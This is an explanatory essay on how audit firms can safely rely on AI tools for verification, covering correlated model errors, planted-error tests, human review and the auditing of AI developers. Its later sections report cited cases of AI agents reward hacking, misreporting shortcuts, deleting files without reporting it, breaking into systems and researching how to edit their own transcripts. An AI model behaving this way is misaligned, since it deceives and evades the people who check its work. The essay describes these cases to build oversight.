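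By the same formula, if the firm bears the whole loss but outsiders discover only half of the failures, it again saves just $15,000. Missed misstatements are hard to discover, so even a firm that answers for everything will tend to spend too little on checking. Heavier penalties could in theory make up the difference, but they might also drive more good managers away from public-company audits. Finding more of the failures, through seeded errors and rechecks of old work, would strengthen the incentive to check without making any single mistake ruinous.

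It therefore makes sense to keep the partner fully responsible for the opinion and to hold the firm's leaders responsible for whether the partner can do the job. The leaders decide how many audits each partner has, what training reviewers get, whether a tool's test results reach the people who use it, and what happens to a partner who misses a deadline to redo a bad test. If a partner signs off a weak revenue test because the firm allowed three hours to review the whole file, penalising only the partner would leave that time limit in place for the next one.

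## Drawing up a plan for relying on AI verification

Before an audit starts, the partner should know which AI results the team may accept, who will check them, and what would make the team stop relying on them. Firms have had decades to work this out for offshore staff and older decision aids. Much of what they learned applies to AI, but remedies that change a person's habits or incentives mostly do not.

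### What carries over from offshore staff and older aids

| | Offshore staff | Checklists and formulas | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | Limited by working hours | Fast, but people supply the inputs | Can read every document |
| Repeated errors | Mostly on one person's audits | On every audit that uses the form | On every audit that uses the same version |
| Changes | People join, leave and learn | When the firm revises the form | Whenever the supplier replaces the model |
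| Explanation | The reviewer can question the preparer | Anyone can read the rule | Fluent, but may not match what the system did |
| Incentives | Pay, workload and promotion | None, though users can steer the inputs | Training and the stated test for acceptance |

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use language models, describes a government payroll audit in which ChatGPT matched regulations to accounting records with 96% accuracy and cut verification time by 83%. That accuracy would still leave 200 wrong matches in 5,000 records. As with offshore work, the firm has to spend some of the saved hours on review. If the matching used to take 100 hours, the team could spend 50 of the 83 hours it saved on checking and still finish sooner.

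Errors also spread differently with AI than with offshore preparers. Suppose a firm has 200 audits with contracts to read, and any given reader has a 10% chance of misunderstanding amendments. With a different offshore preparer on each audit, about 20 audits would have the problem. With a single AI system, there is a 90% chance that none of them has it and a 10% chance that all 200 do. The average is 20 either way, but a bad outcome is much worse with AI. On the other hand, testing a few audits reveals more about the rest when they all use the same system, and the firm can fix a fault once and rerun the old contracts.

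This advantage lasts only until the system changes. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs its Technology Faculty Board, points out that most AI tools in auditing are features added to existing products. The audit firm may therefore have to negotiate for advance notice of changes so that it can retest the tools.

Questioning the preparer works less well with AI. In the lift company's revenue test, asking how the preparer had cleared the differences exposed a bad instruction. But according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models asked about shortcuts they had taken in cybersecurity tests did not consistently acknowledge them, and their written reasoning often did not mention them. A reviewer should rely on the source documents and a record of the AI's actions,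 and treat the AI's own account as a lead to follow up.

Incentives matter for AI, as they do for an offshore preparer whose manager counts completed tickets. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. A firm should therefore not accept a workpaper from a person or an AI just because every row is complete.

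But a firm cannot threaten an AI system's career, and coaching it on one audit will not improve the next unless somebody changes its instructions. There is also little reason to expect that announcing a face-to-face review would improve its work, as it did for human preparers. Stating the purpose of a test, asking for a list of anything unusual and rechecking a random sample also apply to AI systems, because they don't depend on the preparer's motives.

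### Separating mechanical checks from judgments

Some AI output has a right answer that an ordinary program can confirm. A program can add up the contract list again, or check that a price the AI quoted appears on the cited page and agrees with the ledger. Human review of this work can be light, but someone still has to confirm that the folder contains every contract and that the program tests the right thing, and resolve any mismatches.

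*AUDITFLOW* (2026) describes a system built this way for company filings. AI agents choose what to inspect, while deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input, retrieve the facts and do the arithmetic. A reviewer can rerun the calculations but still has to judge whether the agents inspected the right things. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK similarly told ICAEW that firms that want generative AI to analyse data should build a more rules-based tool alongside it, because generative AI is probabilistic.

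The record also has to show what the AI tested. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent reviewed 300 programs that it could run. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran any commands, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. An audit agent could similarly recalculate its own version of a client's schedule instead of the original, so the workpaper should identify the file that the agent tested.

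AI reviewers seem much weaker on questions that no program can settle, such as whether a salesperson's emailed promise changes a contract or whether an asset has lost value. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, the written rules that guide AI coding agents. No automatic test can prove these files correct. Three leading AI agents raised only 1.3–3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. This figure doesn't count useful concerns that the human reviewers missed, but it is far too low for the AI to replace them.

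In several cases, the AI reviewer also obeyed the rules in the file it was supposed to review. A client's memo could influence an audit tool in the same way, by accident or on purpose. Persuasive wording is a related risk. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes a test of models as financial auditors. The models could often find mechanical evidence, such as changes to a trading system's risk limits, but were unreliable when a claim was worded to mislead them.

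Reading contracts falls between these extremes, because people can easily check the clauses an AI quotes but not the ones it overlooks. Some errors also appear only when a reader combines several documents. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which models' accuracy fell by 60–90% when filings had a layered, multi-document structure. Today's models probably do better, but a firm should still test whether its tool can read a contract together with its amendments.

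The depth of human review can depend on the type of task. For recalculations, people check the inputs and the exceptions. For contract reading, they also read some of the contracts that the AI passed. For judgments, the reviewer should form a view from the evidence before seeing the AI's answer.

### Reading 5,000 contracts with two AIs

Suppose a larger lift company has 5,000 contracts and 100 of them contain an error. The first AI flags 90 of these and misses ten. A second AI then reads every contract the first one passed. For now, assume neither raises false alarms.

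If the second AI catches 80% of the ten errors and its misses are independent of the first AI's, two errors remain. But if neither AI can detect five of the ten, perhaps because both ignore amendments stored in a separate file, the second AI catches only 80% of the other five, and six errors remain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers both cases. If the two AIs miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

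p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With overall miss rates of 10% and 20%, the shared miss rate is 2% + 12% × ρ, so six shared misses in 100 correspond to a correlation of one third. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and found a correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. With that correlation, five of the 100 errors would remain. The figure may be different for contracts, but six shared misses is a much more realistic guess than two.

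Using models from different families helps only modestly. In tests based on the models' internal activity rather than their answers, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce the shared misses in the contract example from about 6.3 to 5.1. Halving the second AI's miss rate to 10%, with the correlation still at one third, would reduce them from six to four. A firm choosing a second AI should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

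But more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found this even among models with different developers and designs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

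Adding more AIs soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth only about two independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth four to six independent votes, which suggests that adding a person adds more independent judgment than adding another model. But the comparison may favour people, because a majority of 100 people decided which answers counted as right.

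Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. An audit firm should therefore plant errors in contracts and count how many get past all of its AIs. With 200 planted errors, the two AIs in the example would be expected to both miss about four if they were independent and about 12 if they shared the blind spot, which is usually a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart.

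Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no known answers. The firm asks each AI two separate questions, such as whether a customer can cancel a contract early and whether the customer is unable to. If both AIs say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both AIs give the same wrong answers without contradicting themselves, so it cannot replace planted errors.

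### How to use the second AI

A majority vote is a poor way to combine AI reviews. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded many correct answers. An audit team that uses two AIs should instead have a person look at any contract that either one flags.

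The second AI should start in a new session, without being told who did the first review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own code as more correct than identical code attributed to others. A different model may also notice different things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that an AI had written. A review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of them, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than its being different.

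The second AI should flag problems without correcting them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes cases in which an AI reviewer replaced correct code with code that failed. In an audit, a change like that could erase the first AI's correct reading of a contract before anyone saw it.

An 80% catch rate may also be optimistic, because the errors that reach the second AI have already survived one check. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on code changes that had passed a standard set of tests. By a stricter standard, 55 of the 90 changes were wrong. The models accepted 65–78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45–51% at high effort. The stricter standard may have been too demanding for 32 of the 55, so the true miss rates could be lower. If the second AI in the contract example caught only 55% of the ten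 errors the first one missed, four or five would remain even without a shared blind spot.

False alarms also add work, because someone has to clear them. The same models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. At that rate, the second AI would wrongly flag about 420 of the 4,900 correct contracts. Some AI reviewers do much worse. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code that AI agents had written. The lenient ones accepted 77–95% of wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of correct code. Before a firm pays for a second AI, it should measure how often that AI accepts wrong work and how often it rejects correct work.

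### Where people should look

With six errors left among 4,906 passed contracts, a random human check of 200 has only about a 22% chance of including even one of them:

1 − (1 − 200/4,906)⁶ ≈ 22%

For a 95% chance, someone would have to read about 1,930 contracts, which would take over 480 hours at 15 minutes each. If the check of 200 finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident only that no more than about 73 remain. A random check will therefore usually reveal that the AIs have failed badly, but it can easily miss the last few errors.

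People can find more errors by looking where the AIs are likely to share a weakness. Suppose the five errors that neither AI can detect are all among 400 contracts with amendments. If the team reads 100 of those 400, it has about a 76% chance of finding at least one error, and it can then read the rest. The other 100 contracts in the sample should still come from the whole population, because the firm may have guessed wrong about the weakness.

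A check against different evidence may be even better value. A program could compare each customer's payments with the revenue in the ledger, without reading the contract. It would flag a customer who paid for nine months instead of 12, even if both AIs had missed the free period. If this check caught 60% of the six remaining errors, two or three would be left.

Six errors may not matter much. If each overstates revenue by $300, they total $1,800 in a company with $5 million of revenue. Missing 6% of errors is also well below the 12.5% detection risk that the lift company's auditor could accept in the earlier example. The larger danger is that a team will believe it is missing only 2% and drop other tests, such as asking customers what they agreed to.

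### When an agent reports work it did not do

These calculations assume that the AIs actually read the contracts. An agent might instead produce a convincing workpaper by taking a shortcut, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published measurements of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

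OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Rates can also differ within a model family: Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 18.6%. An audit firm therefore needs results for the exact model it uses.

Even a low rate matters in a large job. If a firm divided the 5,000 contracts into 100 batches and each had a 0.8% chance of involving a shortcut, the chance of at least one shortcut would be about 55%. Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more tempting shortcuts than reading contracts does, so the rate in an audit could be lower. It could be higher if the firm gives the agent an impossible task. When AISI accidentally set an unsolvable task, the model tried to get into the institute's systems. An agent needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot open a contract.

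Auditors call the human version of this problem premature sign-off, which means signing for a procedure without completing it. At BF Borgers, staff applied three people's sign-offs within seconds of each other. The rates for agents and auditors can't be compared reliably, because Gray Swan can record everything an agent does in a test and nobody observes auditors that closely. But in both cases the file looks complete, and the reviewer has to find out whether the work was done.

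An auditor who signs for a test they skipped usually knows that this is wrong and that it puts their career at risk. AI models face no such risk. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

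Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A firm should therefore prevent agents on different batches from seeing each other's output, and remove rejected work from any shared folder.

A firm can plant shortcuts to help measure the problem. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put detectable shortcuts into computing tasks so that software could record when a model used one. An audit firm could leave a list of supposed answers, some recognisably wrong, in a folder the agent has no reason to open. If the wrong answers appear in the workpaper, the agent copied them.

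The firm should also store the record of the agent's actions where the agent cannot change it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

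### The plan

| Task | Evidence required before reliance | Human check | Stopping condition | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate totals and match payments | A program anyone can rerun, and a file count that agrees with the ledger | Resolve every mismatch | A file is missing, or a rerun gives a different answer | Audit senior |
| Read the 5,000 contracts | Miss rates on planted errors for these versions, including errors both AIs missed | Read every contract that either AI flags, 100 random passes and 100 passes from risky groups | Two errors among the random passes, or a change of version | Audit manager |
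| Judge unusual terms and estimates | The source documents, including those that contradict the AI's answer | Form a view before seeing the AI's | A material difference that nobody can explain | Engagement partner |
| Confirm that the AI did the work | A record of its actions that it cannot edit | Compare the record with the workpaper for a few batches | Any procedure reported but not done | Head of the firm's AI tools |

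The team should set the stopping conditions before it sees any results, because near a deadline it will always have a reason to carry on. If the AIs have missed six errors, the 100 random passes have about a 12% chance of including at least one. If the team finds one error, it should therefore look for the cause and read similar contracts. The chance of finding two or more is below 1%, so two errors would suggest that the AIs are missing far more than the team assumed. The team should then stop relying on them until it knows why.

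The order of the tasks matters too. The FRC warns that small errors can grow as one part of an AI system passes its output to the next. If a second AI reads only the contracts on the first one's list, it will not detect any that are missing, so the team should compare that list with the ledger first.

Each role in the table needs a named person with the authority to stop the work. The engagement partner is still responsible for the whole audit. Small firms may have nobody to run the tests on planted errors. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, says these firms will rely heavily on outside technology providers. They should ask the provider for its miss rates, and could still plant 20 or 30 errors of their own to detect any large discrepancy from those rates.

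### Auditing AI developers

The same plan could help with audits of AI developers. Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. Some audit questions may be mechanical, such as whether the developer tested the same version it released, while others will need judgment, such as whether its safeguards are good enough.

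The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be to get complete evidence. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. An auditor who received only some of a company's contracts would have the same problem. Auditors of AI developers should check the number of transcripts they receive against an independent count, such as one from computing or billing records, before they analyse any.

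Auditors will probably have to use AI for much of the analysis. In the investigation run by the evaluation organisation METR, there were over a thousand very long transcripts, and the investigators had to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents" (METR, 2026). Auditors could add known incidents to copies of the transcripts and count how many the agents find. They should also read some of the transcripts in which the agents found no problems. If the developer's own model does the analysis, it may judge its own behaviour too leniently, so a model from at least one other developer should read the same material.

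METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for using AI models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. This arrangement is reasonable for a one-off investigation, but an auditor that returns every year should pay for its own computing so that its budget doesn't depend on the company it is judging. The auditor also needs a stopping condition that the developer cannot negotiate away. If the transcripts are incomplete or the agents could have edited them, the auditor should report that it cannot reach a conclusion.
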